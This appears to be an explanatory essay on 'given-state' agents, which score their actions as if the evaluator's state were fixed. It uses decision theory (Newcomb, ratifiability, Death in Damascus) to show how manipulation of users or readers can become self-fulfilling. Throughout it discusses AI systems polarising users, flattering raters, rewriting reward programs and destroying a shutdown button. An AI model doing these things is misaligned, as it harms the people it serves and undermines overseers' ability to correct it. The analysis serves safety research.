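# When an agent takes its evaluator's state as given: self-fulfilling manipulation and how to prevent it

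## What does it mean for an agent to take its evaluator's state as given?

An AI system that learns from feedback has an evaluator, a person or mechanism whose response determines the system's score. The evaluator can be a user who clicks on a post or scrolls past it, or a program that computes a reward. Its response depends on its state, meaning its current beliefs, preferences or settings, and the system's actions can often change that state. Manipulation here means changing the evaluator's state in a way the designers did not want.

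Some proposals try to prevent manipulation by having the agent choose as if the evaluator's state were already fixed, whatever the agent does. This removes a reason to manipulate, but the agent still has to estimate what that state is, and it may do so by predicting its own behaviour. Then whichever behaviour it expects of itself, manipulation or honesty, can look like the best choice. The literature has no standard name for this. "Self-fulfilling manipulation" describes the bad case, and understanding it takes ideas from both AI alignment and the philosophy of decision.

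### A recommender and the tastes it serves

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey et al., 2021) describes a simple case in which an algorithm recommends a series of posts to a user and is scored on the user's clicks. The designers want it to recommend posts that fit the user's interests, not polarising posts that make the user's clicks more predictable. Both kinds of post can raise the score, because a click counts the same whether or not earlier posts have changed the user's tastes.

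Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) give a toy numerical example in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. Bob would rather never see conspiracy theories. The first time the system shows him one, it loses 100 points, because Bob still judges by his original preferences. But seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and the system then earns 100 points each time it shows him another. Over three or more steps, the policy with the highest total therefore turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist.

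An ordinary maximiser counts every effect of its actions on its score, including effects that come from changing the evaluator. For a recommender scored on clicks, the user's taste is one more part of the environment that affects the score, so a good enough optimiser will influence it, even with no special interest in polarising anyone. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) describes a simulation by Evans and colleagues that used Q-learning, a trial-and-error method that estimates how much each action is worth in each situation. The algorithm learned to polarise users with its early recommendations so that later ones, which catered to the polarisation, succeeded more consistently.

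Evidence from real feeds is more mixed. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned active US users of X to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Switching from the chronological to the algorithmic feed raised engagement and made users' political opinions more conservative. Earlier experiments that switched off the algorithm on Meta's platforms had found no political effects. So a feed can sometimes change its users' opinions, but the incentive argument depends on a separate question, whether the algorithm scored better *because* those opinions changed.

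Everitt and colleagues give a test for when such an incentive is possible. In a diagram with arrows from causes to effects, there must be a path from the agent's decision, through the variable in question, to the score. Here the path runs from posts to opinions to clicks, so the agent may have a control incentive over opinions, which means it has a reason to influence them because doing so raises its score. The diagram shows only that the incentive can exist, not how strong it is.

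Penalising bad influence would require somebody to write down which tastes and opinions a user ought to end up with. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, call a part of the world "delicate" when it is both hard to specify a reward for and vulnerable to deliberate manipulation, and a person's political beliefs are one of their examples. For delicate things, they prefer to remove the agent's incentive to influence them than to try to reward the right influence. The agent still pursues clicks, but its objective doesn't count any clicks it could gain by changing the user.

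### Expected value, intervention and Newcomb's problem

The expected value of an option is the average value of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives the example of a student deciding whether to study. She has a 90% chance of passing if she studies and a 20% chance if she doesn't. Passing is worth 1 to her if she studied and 5 if she didn't, because she also had fun. Failing is worth −8 if she studied and −2 if she didn't. The expected value is therefore 0.1 for studying and −0.6 for not studying.

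Now suppose the student reasons that she will either pass or fail, and that either way she will be happier if she did not study. She is using the same probability of passing for both options, so not studying comes out at least 4 points ahead, whatever that probability is. This is a mistake, because studying changes her chances. An agent that takes its evaluator's state as given deliberately reasons the same way, using the same probabilities for the evaluator's state whichever action it considers.

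Probabilities can depend on an action in two ways. Conditioning, written P(e | a), gives the probability of a state e after learning that action a occurred. Intervention, written P(e | do(a)), gives the probability of e if something outside sets the action to a, cutting it off from its usual causes. The two can differ a lot. In a recommender's logs, users who received inflammatory posts may well have partisan tastes, but this could be partly because the recommender sends such posts to people who already like them. Conditioning includes the whole correlation between posts and tastes, while intervention includes only the posts' effect on the user.

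Evidential decision theory weights each outcome by its probability conditional on the action, while causal decision theory weights it by how likely the action is to bring it about. The two theories usually agree, as they do in the student example.

Evidential and causal decision theory disagree in Newcomb's problem. Robert Nozick presented it in 1969 and named it after the physicist William Newcomb, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*. A transparent box holds £1,000, and an opaque box holds either £1,000,000 or nothing. The chooser may take only the opaque box or take both. A reliable predictor has already put £1,000,000 in the opaque box if it predicted the chooser would take only that box, and left it empty if it predicted the chooser would take both. If the predictor is right 95% of the time, the evidential calculation gives an expected payoff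 of £950,000 for taking one box and £51,000 for taking both, so it favours taking one. Causal decision theorists answer that the choice cannot change what is already in the opaque box, so taking both yields £1,000 more either way. Philosophers have debated the problem for over fifty years without reaching a consensus.

### The rule

Write p for the agent's self-prediction, the probabilities it assigns to its own possible actions. An agent that takes its evaluator's state as given values an action a as follows:

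V(a; p) = Σₑ q(e) · u(a, e), where q(e) = Σₐ′ p(a′) · P(e | do(a′))

Here e is a possible state of the evaluator, and u(a, e) is the score an evaluator in that state would give action a. The second formula defines the imputed state q, a probability distribution over the evaluator's possible states. To compute q, the agent works out how each action a′ it might take would affect the evaluator, and weights each result by p(a′), the probability that it will take that action. The first formula then scores every action against this same distribution, so which action is being scored affects u but not q.

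An ordinary maximiser differs only in using Σₑ P(e | do(a)) · u(a, e), which has a separate distribution over the evaluator's state for each option. We can call an agent that follows the first rule a "given-state agent", though the label is not standard.

Some invented numbers may help. A recommender picks one of two feeds for a user whose taste will turn out either mild or partisan.

| Feed | Clicks if taste is mild | Clicks if taste is partisan | Chance that this feed makes taste partisan |
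|---|---|---|---|
| Varied | 6 | 3 | 10% |
| Inflammatory | 4 | 9 | 90% |

The ordinary maximiser expects 0.9 × 6 + 0.1 × 3 = 5.7 clicks from the varied feed and 0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × 9 = 8.5 from the inflammatory one, so it picks the inflammatory feed. A given-state agent that thinks it is 10% likely to choose the inflammatory feed puts the chance of a partisan taste at 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 18% and uses that figure for both options. The varied feed now scores 5.46 and the inflammatory feed 4.90, so the agent chooses the varied feed. It gets 5.7 clicks on average when it could have had 8.5, a loss the designer accepts by adopting the rule.

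The formula closely resembles one in causal decision theory. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher David Lewis computed an act's expected utility by listing hypotheses about how outcomes depend on the agent's acts and weighting them by probabilities that stay the same for every act. Fixed weights make sense there because the act has no influence over which hypothesis is true. The given-state agent treats the user's taste the way a causal decision theorist treats the contents of the opaque box in Newcomb's problem. But the agent can change the user's taste, whereas the chooser can't change what is in the box, so the given-state agent leaves out an effect that it can predict.

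An agent that takes its evaluator's state as given can still notice that state and respond to it. Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this with an agent hurrying to an ice-cream cone before it melts. The long way round earns 1 point and the short way earns 10, but a person is standing on the short path, and the agent could push them into the river. An ordinary maximiser pushes the person in and takes the short way. An agent that scores its options as if the person will stay on the path whatever it does gains nothing by pushing, so it goes the long way. If the person ends up in the river for some other reason, this agent notices and takes the short way.

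An agent can still change the state in the world even if its calculation holds that state fixed. In a simulated recommender from the same paper, users grow more interested in whatever topic they see. Removing the incentive to change users' preferences slowed the drift in those preferences but didn't stop it, and even random recommendations caused some drift. Farquhar and colleagues therefore also rely on a condition they call stability, which requires that unintended side effects be unlikely to do harm. They regard stability as hard to prove.

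### Where the rule comes from

Jessica Taylor, an alignment researcher, published the rule in a 2016 post titled *Maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel*, and credited the idea to Chris Olah. The motivating example is an agent that maximises a reward signal computed by a program the agent could rewrite. Taylor and Olah wanted the agent to pursue reward while ignoring any effect that passes through the program's source code. Taylor compared the result to utility indifference, an earlier idea for making an agent indifferent to whether someone presses its off switch, and illustrated it with a four-action game about a shutdown button.

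The definition uses two probability distributions over actions. Draw one action from a distribution d and let it determine the channel, which for the recommender is the user's taste. Then draw a second action, independently, from a distribution d′, and let it produce the outcome with the channel forced to the value that the first draw gave it. The value of d′ against d is the average utility that results. In the notation above, it equals

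Σₐ d′(a) · V(a; d)

so d does the work of the self-prediction and d′ is the policy under assessment.

Taylor counts d as optimal when no alternative d′ scores higher against d than d itself does. That is, the agent's policy must be a best response to the evaluator's state that the policy itself produces. The sum is a weighted average of the values V(a; d), so it is highest when all the weight falls on actions that share the top value. A distribution d is therefore optimal exactly when every action it gives positive probability maximizes V(a; d), where d determines the imputed state.

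In the recommender example, choosing the varied feed with certainty passes the test, because the imputed chance of a partisan taste is then 10%. At that chance, the varied feed scores 5.7 and the inflammatory one scores 4.5.

Taylor warned that defining the channel precisely would be difficult in any practical application. That seems right, and it is probably harder for people than for source code, because a user's taste has no clear boundary with the rest of the user.

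### Frozen state, baseline policy or self-prediction

A designer could build q from a snapshot of the evaluator's state instead of from the agent's own predicted behaviour. Everitt and colleagues suggest rewarding the recommender for the clicks predicted by a separately trained model of the user's original preferences, so that later changes in the user add nothing to its reward. Carroll and colleagues analyse the same idea as "initial reward", which evaluates everything that follows by the person's starting preferences. If the user's taste in the example is frozen at mild, the varied feed scores 6 and the inflammatory one scores 4.

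The snapshot must stay fixed, though. Everitt and colleagues point out that the model must predict what the original user would click, unaffected by posts the user has already read. *Discovering Agents* (2022) adds that designers commonly train such models on past clicks, so the predictions change when people's reactions to content change.

The designer can also compute q using a baseline policy, a fixed reference behaviour, in place of the agent's own. For example, the "natural shifts reward" that Carroll and colleagues examine weights each way the person might evaluate things by how probable it would have been if the system had done nothing.

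The agent can instead use its own predicted policy, as Taylor and Olah proposed. When the self-prediction is accurate, q is the distribution that the evaluator's state will actually have, whereas a snapshot goes stale and a baseline describes a world in which the agent behaves differently. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) applies a version of this idea to training. Its method draws two actions independently from the agent's current policy. The agent carries out one of them, which may corrupt the feedback channel, and learns from the supervisor's feedback on the other.

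The guarantee assumes that corruption adds the same amount to the feedback on every action. u(a, e) is then the sum of a term that depends only on the action and a term that depends only on the evaluator's state. The second term is the same for every action, so the self-prediction cannot affect which action ranks highest. Tastes do not satisfy this assumption. A partisan user clicks more on inflammatory posts and less on varied ones, so the ranking of the two feeds depends on q.

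Farquhar and colleagues advise against letting the imputed state depend on the agent's current policy, because the standard proofs that learning converges would no longer apply. A more basic problem is that a self-prediction makes q depend on the choice the agent is using q to make, whereas a frozen state or a baseline policy fixes q before the agent starts to deliberate. If the recommender in the example thinks it has a 50% chance of picking the inflammatory feed, instead of 10%, the imputed chance of a partisan taste rises from 18% to 50%. The inflammatory feed now wins by 6.5 to 4.5, although the user and the posts are the same.

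## How can manipulating the evaluator become a self-fulfilling choice?

A smaller invented example shows why the recommender's choice followed its self-prediction. An AI system writes reports for a reader, who scores each one after reading it. The system can write an honest report (H) or one that also shifts the reader's taste in favour of reports like itself (M). The reader's taste is unmanipulated (n) after H and manipulated (m) after M.

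| Report | Score if the reader's taste is n | Score if the reader's taste is m | Taste the report produces |
|---|---|---|---|
| H | 8 | 3 | n |
| M | 2 | 7 | m |

Let p be the probability the agent assigns to its choosing M. Because M always produces m and H always produces n, the imputed chance of a manipulated taste is also p. A given-state agent therefore values its two options as

V(H) = 8(1 − p) + 3p = 8 − 5p

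V(M) = 2(1 − p) + 7p = 2 + 5p

Both values equal 5 when p = 0.6. The agent prefers H when p is lower and M when p is higher.

An agent that is certain it will be honest has p = 0. It compares 8 for honest work with 2 for M, so it does honest work, as it predicted. An agent that is certain it will manipulate has p = 1. It expects the reader's taste to be m by the time the scoring happens, and such a reader gives honest work 3 and M 7, so it produces M and has also predicted itself correctly. Its forecast of the reader is accurate, but only because the agent is about to make the reader's taste m, and under the rule, the agent can't use that fact when it compares its options.

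An ordinary maximiser compares 8 with 7 and stays honest. So in this example the safety measure creates the risk that the agent will manipulate the reader, and an agent that does so also gets a lower score than the ordinary maximiser.

### Why the agent accepts a lower score

The ordinary maximiser's gain from switching from H to M is u(M,m) − u(H,n), which we can split in two:

[u(M,m) − u(H,m)] + [u(H,m) − u(H,n)] = 4 − 5 = −1

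The first bracket is M's lead over H with a manipulated reader. The second is the change in the score for honest work when the reader's taste is manipulated, a loss of 5 points. A given-state agent that expects to choose M counts only the first bracket, because it assumes the reader will be harsh on honest work whatever it does. The rule makes the agent ignore the benefits of influencing the reader, as the designers wanted, but also the losses.

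The agent in this position has no control incentive over the reader's taste according to the diagram test from Everitt and colleagues, yet it manipulates the reader anyway. *Counterfactual control incentives* (Stuart Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman, 2021) examines cases where the ignored variable and the score are statistically related. Armstrong warned in the comments below the post that an agent could then learn to behave as if it were specifically manipulating the variable.

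The loop also depends on the agent inferring the reader's state from its own behaviour. In *A brief note on factoring out certain variables*, a reply to Taylor and Olah, Armstrong suggested using a separate distribution over actions that the agent does not optimise. The probability of m in the example would then be constant, and the agent would choose the same report whatever it expected itself to do.

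### When manipulation pays

Suppose the manipulated reader gives M a score of 10 instead of 7, with the other numbers unchanged. Then V(M) = 2 + 8p, and M wins when 2 + 8p > 8 − 5p, or p > 6/13 (about 46%).

The ordinary maximiser now compares 8 points for honesty with 10 for manipulation, so it always manipulates. The given-state agent manipulates only if it already thinks it is fairly likely to. If it puts that probability below 46%, it stays honest and gives up 2 points, as the designers hoped.

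In both versions, the rule makes the agent's choice depend on what it predicts it will do. This helps here, where the agent would otherwise definitely manipulate, and hurts in the first version, where it would otherwise definitely be honest. A designer who doesn't know how much a manipulated evaluator would reward manipulation can't tell which version applies, and finding out by experiment would require manipulating someone.

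### The threshold in general

With two actions and two states, two differences determine the threshold. Write L_H = u(H,n) − u(M,n) for honesty's lead with an unmanipulated evaluator, and L_M = u(M,m) − u(H,m) for manipulation's lead with a manipulated one. Then

V(M) − V(H) = p · L_M − (1 − p) · L_H

If both leads are positive, M wins whenever

p > L_H / (L_H + L_M)

In the first version, L_H is 6 and L_M is 4, so the threshold is 0.6. Raising u(M,m) to 10 raises L_M to 7, which lowers the threshold to 6/13, or about 0.46. The more strongly a manipulated evaluator prefers manipulation, the lower the probability the agent must assign to its own manipulation before it chooses to manipulate.

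Adding the same amount to both of the manipulated reader's scores doesn't move the threshold. If that reader gives 6 for honest work and 10 for M, instead of 3 and 7, L_M is still 4 and the threshold is still 0.6. But the ordinary maximiser, which used to be honest, now compares 8 with 10 and manipulates. An evaluator who becomes more generous to everything therefore tempts an ordinary maximiser but has no effect on a given-state agent, whose choice depends on whether the evaluator's ranking of the options reverses.

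Uesato and colleagues describe a personal assistant that regularly asks its user how satisfied they are. The assistant might shift the user towards giving high ratings in general, or towards preferences that simple rules can describe. The first change resembles the uniform bonus that their guarantee allows for. The second could produce the trap by changing which answers the user prefers.

Uesato and colleagues call the kind of action that breaks the guarantee "self-aggrandizing", meaning that it raises the observed feedback for queries about that same action. M is an example, because carrying it out raises its score from 2 to 7. Under their method of separate draws, a policy that chooses M with probability p gets average feedback of 2 + 5p on a query about M and 8 − 5p on a query about H, which equal V(M) and V(H). They suspect that their method could still avoid tampering if the agent is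 unlikely enough to select self-aggrandizing actions at each step, but they leave the proof to future work. In this example, the probability of choosing M would have to be below 60%.

Influence is rarely certain, so the formula needs one more piece. Let r_M be the chance that M leaves the evaluator manipulated, and r_H the chance that the evaluator ends up in the same state after H. The imputed chance of m has to exceed L_H / (L_H + L_M), which we can call q\*, before M wins. Provided that q\* lies between r_H and r_M, the threshold for the self-prediction is

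p\* = (q\* − r_H) / (r_M − r_H)

In the recommender example, the varied feed gets 2 more clicks than the inflammatory feed if the user's taste is mild, and the inflammatory feed gets 6 more if it is partisan, so q\* is 2/(2 + 6), or 25%. The varied feed has a 10% chance of making the taste partisan and the inflammatory feed has a 90% chance, so p\* is (0.25 − 0.10)/(0.90 − 0.10), or 18.75%. This is between the self-predictions of 10% and 50% that led the recommender to choose different feeds.

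M cannot become a self-fulfilling choice if its influence is too weak. If M changed only half of its readers, the agent could never impute more than a 50% chance to a manipulated taste, and it chooses M only when that chance exceeds 60%. If other causes gave more than 60% of readers taste m even after honest work, the agent would choose M whatever it predicted about itself. That choice would not be self-fulfilling either, because the agent would be catering to a taste that most readers were going to have anyway.

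### Influence and payoff in a single act

For M to confirm itself, M must score at least as well as every alternative once the evaluator is manipulated:

u(M,m) ≥ u(a,m) for every available action a

If M only sometimes succeeds in changing the evaluator, the same inequality has to hold on average over the states that M tends to produce. The condition doesn't include the score for honest work with an unmanipulated evaluator, so an agent can settle on a score of 7 when 8 was available.

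The condition is hard to meet because a given-state agent gets no credit for changing the evaluator. M must change the evaluator and also be the act that the changed evaluator rates highest on its other merits. We can see how much depends on M doing both by letting the agent separate the two.

Add a third option, X, which is the same report as M with the persuasion taken out. It leaves the reader's taste at n, and because persuading people takes some effort, X scores one point more than M with either kind of reader. That makes u(X,n) = 3 and u(X,m) = 8. With p still standing for the probability of M,

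V(X) = 3 + 5p

This is one point more than V(M) at every value of p, so M is never the best choice. An agent certain it would choose M would find that X scores 8, M scores 7 and H scores 3, so it would switch to X. But X leaves the reader unmanipulated, so once the agent expected to choose X, it would impute the taste n, where H scores 8, X scores 3 and M scores 2. It would then do honest work. Honesty is therefore the only ratifiable choice, meaning the only one that is still best once the agent is certain of it. The same holds in the version where M earns 10, because X then earns 11.

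X is a bad report for an honest reader, but it still keeps the agent from settling on M. It only needs to do better than M with a manipulated reader.

If persuasion doesn't lower the agent's score, X and M always score the same, so an agent that is certain it will choose M finds them tied at 7, with H at 3. M still meets the condition because no option scores higher, but the agent no longer has a reason to prefer it to X. If the agent broke the tie in favour of X often enough to bring p below 0.6, it would prefer honest work.

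Armstrong and Gorman's example has this form when we apply the rule to it. A mobile game matches a new player against a stronger opponent, who carries either an ordinary longsword or a flashy, expensive sword that is no better in play. A player who loses to the flashy sword overrates it and buys one. If the matchmaking agent takes the player's ranking of the swords as given, it predicts the same purchase whichever opponent it picks, so the two opponents score equally whatever the agent predicts about its own choice. If finding an opponent with the flashy sword took even slightly more effort, the agent would pick the one with the longsword and not manipulate the player.

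Sometimes, though, removing the persuasion makes the output worse. If a manipulated reader gave X a 6 instead of an 8, M would still score highest with that reader, and manipulation would be self-fulfilling, just as it was before X was available. So whether manipulation is self-fulfilling depends on whether a manipulated evaluator would score some option without the persuasion as high as M.

### Separate acts of interference

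Many standard examples of an AI interfering with its overseers lack the bundled structure. In the shutdown game from *Maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel*, for example, the AI can either produce 10 paperclips or destroy the shutdown button and produce 9. The score is the number of paperclips if nobody presses the button, and 0 for both options if somebody does.

An agent that expects to destroy the button takes it as given that nobody will press it. Leaving the button alone and producing 10 paperclips then scores 10, while destroying it and producing 9 scores 9. Expecting to destroy the button therefore makes destroying it pointless, because the agent's calculation already includes the benefit, just as X had the benefit of the manipulated reader without the effort of persuasion.

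The ice-cream example from Farquhar and colleagues is similar. Pushing the person earns nothing in itself, so an agent that assumed the person was not on the path would score just as well without pushing, and better if pushing took any time or effort.

Rewriting the program that computes a reward will usually be a separate act too, since the edit contributes nothing to the task. An exception would be an edited program that gives full marks only to runs that contain the edit. The edit would then both change the evaluator and earn the changed evaluator's reward, so an agent that took the edited program as given would have a reason to make the edit.

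### Content, flattery and framing

Content that shapes taste is the clearest case of bundling. Farquhar and colleagues suppose that the content a user would find most interesting, given their current world-view, would also radicalise them. A recommender can't easily offer the appeal of such content without its radicalising effect, because both come from the same material. The available choices also matter. As Koen Holtman pointed out in a comment on Armstrong and Gorman's post, if every post an agent can show changes the user's opinions, those opinions will change whatever the agent chooses.

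Carroll and colleagues' example of Bob, a user who dislikes conspiracy theories, also fits. The original Bob would want the system never to show him such posts, while the converted Bob would always want to see them, so the two rank the options differently. If showing a post is worth −100 to the original Bob and +100 to the converted Bob, and showing no post is worth 0 to both, the threshold would be 50%.

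Manipulating the evaluator can be self-fulfilling only if the evaluator gives the score after the act has had its effect. When Carroll and colleagues score everything, including the first conspiracy post, by Bob's final preferences, converting him is optimal even if the system acts only once. They compare this to the usual way of training language models on human feedback, in which people read finished answers and then say which they prefer. They argue that such training may lead a model to win annotators over by flattery, sounding authoritative or hiding information.

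In experiments, flattery has changed people and pleased them at the same time. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* that 11 AI models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. In three experiments with 2,405 participants, even one conversation with a flattering model made people less willing to take responsibility in a conflict. According to the paper's 2025 preprint, participants rated the flattering answers about 9% higher in quality and trusted the flattering model more.

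Later results are more mixed. In Naveed and Fain's *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), about 400 people used one of four versions of the same model to discuss policy questions or get feedback on emails they had written. Participants found the version that put accuracy first less respectful and less satisfying than the others. But the two versions instructed to flatter did no better than the default version, and how often participants changed their opinions did not differ significantly between versions. In *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026), quality ratings rose as answers went from critical to neutral or mildly affirming, then fell when the validation became excessive. Flattery therefore seems to improve ratings only to a limited extent, and the evidence that it changes people depends on what the experimenters measured.

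These experiments leave the trap largely untested. They compare how people who have just been flattered rate flattering answers with how people who haven't been flattered rate plainer ones. In the notation above, they compare u(M,m) with u(H,n), as an ordinary maximiser would, and the 9% difference gives such an agent a reason to flatter. Whether flattery is self-fulfilling for a given-state agent depends on u(H,m), the rating that someone who has just been flattered would give a candid answer. An experimenter could measure this by flattering one group but not another, then asking both to rate the same candid answer.

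The agent's choice also depends on u(M,n), the rating that an unflattered person would give to flattery. If people prefer flattery to candour even before flattery has affected them, L_H is negative. A given-state agent would then flatter them whatever it predicted about its own behaviour.

Framing can be self-fulfilling in the same way, at least in principle. Suppose a summary of a planning dispute presents the whole matter as a question of cost. A reader who accepts that frame will think a good summary is one that covers the costs well, and so will judge this one excellent. The same reader would find a summary without the frame vague. The feature that persuades the reader is also the one the reader rewards, so the writer can't remove the persuasion and still get the same rating.

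### How much counts as one act

Whether influence and its payoff belong to the same choice can depend on how the designers divide behaviour into choices. In an example from Holtman's comment, a site suggests a series of five posts, and the user leaves the first time they decline to click. Each cat post has a 50% chance of a click. The first panda post has only a 40% chance, but a user who clicks on it becomes so keen on pandas that they click on every later panda post. Five panda posts earn 2 clicks on average, and five cat posts earn about 0.97. Holtman's agent, which predicts clicks from the user's original opinions, shows cat posts.

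Now suppose the agent predicts the user's opinions from its own behaviour and makes a single choice between a series of cats and a series of pandas. If it expects to show pandas, it takes the user's later enthusiasm for them as given, so pandas score 2 and cats score 0.97. If it expects to show cats, it takes the user's original opinions as given, so cats score 0.97 and pandas about 0.66. In both cases the series it expects to show scores higher, so the agent chooses it and the expectation comes true.

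Suppose instead that the agent chooses each post separately. Nobody has influenced the user before the first post, so a cat is the better choice there whatever the agent expects to do later. The user then reaches the second post without having seen any pandas, so a cat is better again, and the same is true for the rest of the series. The panda series can't become self-fulfilling, because the first panda is worth showing only for its effect on the user's later opinions, and the agent doesn't count that effect as a benefit.

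Real systems may well make the larger kind of choice. Uesato and colleagues expect that designers who train agents on human approval will ask people to approve high-level actions, such as instructions that a lower-level controller carries out, because people find these easier to judge. They also point out that one high-level action could set off a long sequence of smaller steps that ends in tampering.

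## Which choices are stable, and in what sense?

A given-state agent can be right about itself whether it predicts that it will manipulate or be honest. Decision theorists had studied choices like these for decades before Taylor and Olah proposed the rule, mostly in problems where someone has already forecast what the agent will do. Two of their concepts apply here. An act is ratifiable if it is still best once the agent is certain it will choose it. Deliberational equilibrium is a property of the agent's self-prediction, which may leave it unsure what it will do. The two concepts agree when the agent is certain what it will do, but can differ when it isn't.

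### Ratifiable decisions

Richard Jeffrey introduced ratifiability in the second edition of *The Logic of Decision* (1983). In the definition quoted by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a decision is ratifiable if it selects an act with the highest expected value, given the probabilities the agent thinks it would have after finally deciding on that act.

In Newcomb's problem with a predictor who is right 95% of the time, someone who has finally decided to take only the opaque box is 95% confident that it contains £1,000,000. By those probabilities, taking only the opaque box is worth £950,000 and taking both £951,000, so the decision is not ratifiable. Someone who has finally decided to take both is 95% confident that the opaque box is empty. Taking only the opaque box is then worth £50,000 and taking both £51,000, so this decision is ratifiable.

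The calculation works because Jeffrey separated deciding on an act from performing it. The chooser learns about the prediction from her decision. She can hold that information fixed and work out what each act would be worth, including the one she decided against. Jeffrey hoped this would make evidential decision theory agree with causal decision theory, but he later conceded that it doesn't always do so.

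A decision can also have different consequences from the act it selects. The encyclopedia's example is a driver who comes to a flooded road. Driving through would save time, but deciding to drive through may be a mistake, because the water might be deep enough to swamp the car.

An AI system can also fail to carry out its decisions. As before, Bob gives a conspiracy post −100 before his conversion and +100 after it. If a filter blocks 60% of such posts and the system decides to show Bob one, he has only a 40% chance of being a convert when he gives his score. At that chance, a post has an expected score of 0.4 × 100 − 0.6 × 100 = −20 and no post scores 0, so the decision is not ratifiable. But showing the post is still the best act given that it happens, because a post that gets past the filter converts Bob, who then gives it 100.

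Skyrms (1990), in *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision*, defines ratifiability by the act itself. An act is ratifiable if no alternative has a higher expected value given the probabilities that the agent would have after learning that it had performed the act. For a given-state agent, the corresponding condition for an action a is

Σₑ P(e | do(a)) · u(a, e) ≥ Σₑ P(e | do(a)) · u(b, e) for every available action b

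Both sides use the distribution over the evaluator's state that a produces. In the report-writing example, H and M both meet the condition.

Skyrms assumes that the agent can't influence the states, which is true of the boxes in Newcomb's problem but not of an evaluator's state. So although a given-state agent's rule gives it no reason to abandon a ratifiable choice, that choice may not be good, even by the agent's own score.

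### Death in Damascus

Some problems have no ratifiable act. The standard example comes from a 1978 paper by the philosophers Allan Gibbard and William Harper, which Armendt (2019) quotes in *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability*. A man meets Death in Damascus and learns that Death will come for him the next day. He flees to Aleppo, and Death finds him there, because the appointment was for Aleppo all along.

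Gibbard and Harper turn the story into a decision problem by supposing that Death works from an appointment book, written weeks in advance from highly reliable predictions. The man dies only if the book correctly names the city he will be in. He knows all this, and nothing he does now can change the book.

Fusco, in *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist*, puts numbers on the problem. Surviving is worth 10 and dying is worth 0, and the man is practically certain that the book is right. Write p for the probability he assigns to his going to Aleppo. The values of his two options are then

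V(Aleppo) = 10(1 − p)

V(Damascus) = 10p

If he starts out 60% confident that he will stay in Damascus, Aleppo is worth 6 and Damascus 4. But as he sets off for Aleppo, he becomes more confident that he will end up there, and so more confident that the book says Aleppo. By the time he is certain, Aleppo is worth 0 and Damascus 10. If he turns back, the same thing happens in reverse, so neither act is ratifiable.

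### Equilibria of deliberation

Skyrms's book *The Dynamics of Rational Deliberation* (1990) treats deliberation as a loop. The agent calculates the value of each option from its current beliefs, and the result gives it a reason to change its prediction of what it will choose. The new prediction changes its beliefs about the state of the world, so it must recalculate the values. The agent has reached a deliberational equilibrium when recalculating gives it no reason to change its prediction.

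To make this precise, Skyrms compares each option with the "status quo", which is the average value of the options weighted by the probabilities the agent currently assigns to them:

V(status quo) = Σₐ p(a) · V(a; p)

Deliberation "seeks the good" if it raises the probability of an option only when that option is better than the status quo. For the man who is 60% confident of staying in Damascus, the status quo is worth 0.4 × 6 + 0.6 × 4 = 4.8. Aleppo is worth more, at 6, so its probability rises.

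At an equilibrium, no option has a higher value than the status quo. Because the status quo's value is an average of the options' values, this can happen only if every option with a positive probability has the same value and no other option has a higher one. Taylor's definition of an optimal distribution over actions requires the same thing, so the distributions that count as optimal for a given-state agent are its deliberational equilibria.

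In Death in Damascus, the only equilibrium is p = 0.5, where both cities are worth 5. The probabilities are equal only because the problem is symmetric. Armendt suggests adding a small incentive against travel. If staying in Damascus is worth 1 extra point whatever happens, the equilibrium moves to a 45% chance of going to Aleppo, where both options are worth 5.5.

If an agent is certain of an act, its self-prediction is an equilibrium exactly when the act is ratifiable. But the 50–50 self-prediction is an equilibrium even though neither act is ratifiable. Schwarz notes that in easy problems, an agent at equilibrium has decided on one of its options. The man at 50–50 hasn't decided, so he still has to break the tie somehow, and as soon as he knows which city he has picked, the other looks better.

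Philosophers disagree about whether this regret matters. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Frank Arntzenius and James Joyce both accept that rational deliberation can end in a probability distribution. Arntzenius thinks the regret counts against the option the agent then picks, while Joyce thinks it doesn't. Arif Ahmed and Ralph Wedgwood reject both views because they think deliberation should settle on an option.

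The man might avoid the problem by tossing a coin. If Death can't predict how the coin will land, the toss is a third option worth 5, and it is ratifiable, because going straight to either city is also worth 5 once he is certain he will toss. But Skyrms warns that this solution may not be available, because randomising might carry a penalty or the predictor might foresee the result. If tossing the coin lowers his payoff by 1 point, the toss is worth 4 and the man again has no ratifiable option. The 50–50 self-prediction is still an equilibrium, because he can be unsure what he will do without tossing a coin. An AI system that assigns probabilities to its actions and then samples one can, in effect, randomise without a penalty.

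### Self-reinforcing and self-frustrating decisions

*Self-Reinforcing and Self-Frustrating Decisions* (Hare and Hedden, 2015) uses the term "decision dependence" for the view that what you ought to do sometimes depends on what you believe you will do. Expecting to choose an option makes it look worse in a self-frustrating problem, such as Death in Damascus, and better in a self-reinforcing one.

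Fusco gives an example of the self-reinforcing kind. You live in Hoboken, New Jersey, and can either stay there tonight or take a free bus to Secaucus. Yesterday, a very good predictor left $10 in Hoboken if she predicted you would stay, or $15 in Secaucus if she predicted you would go. If p is your probability of going, staying is worth $10(1 − p) to you and going is worth $15p. If you are 25% confident that you will go, staying is worth $7.50 and going is worth $3.75, so you have a reason to stay, although the larger prize is for people who go.

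Both acts are ratifiable. A third equilibrium, at p = 0.4, where each town is worth $6, is unstable. If p slips to 0.39, Hoboken is worth $6.10 and Secaucus $5.85, so deliberation moves p further towards 0. The equilibrium in Death in Damascus is stable, because if the man's probability of going to Aleppo rises from 0.50 to 0.51, Damascus becomes the better option and deliberation brings the probability back down.

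The report-writing example is self-reinforcing too, with equilibria at certain honesty, certain manipulation and an unstable 60% chance of manipulation.

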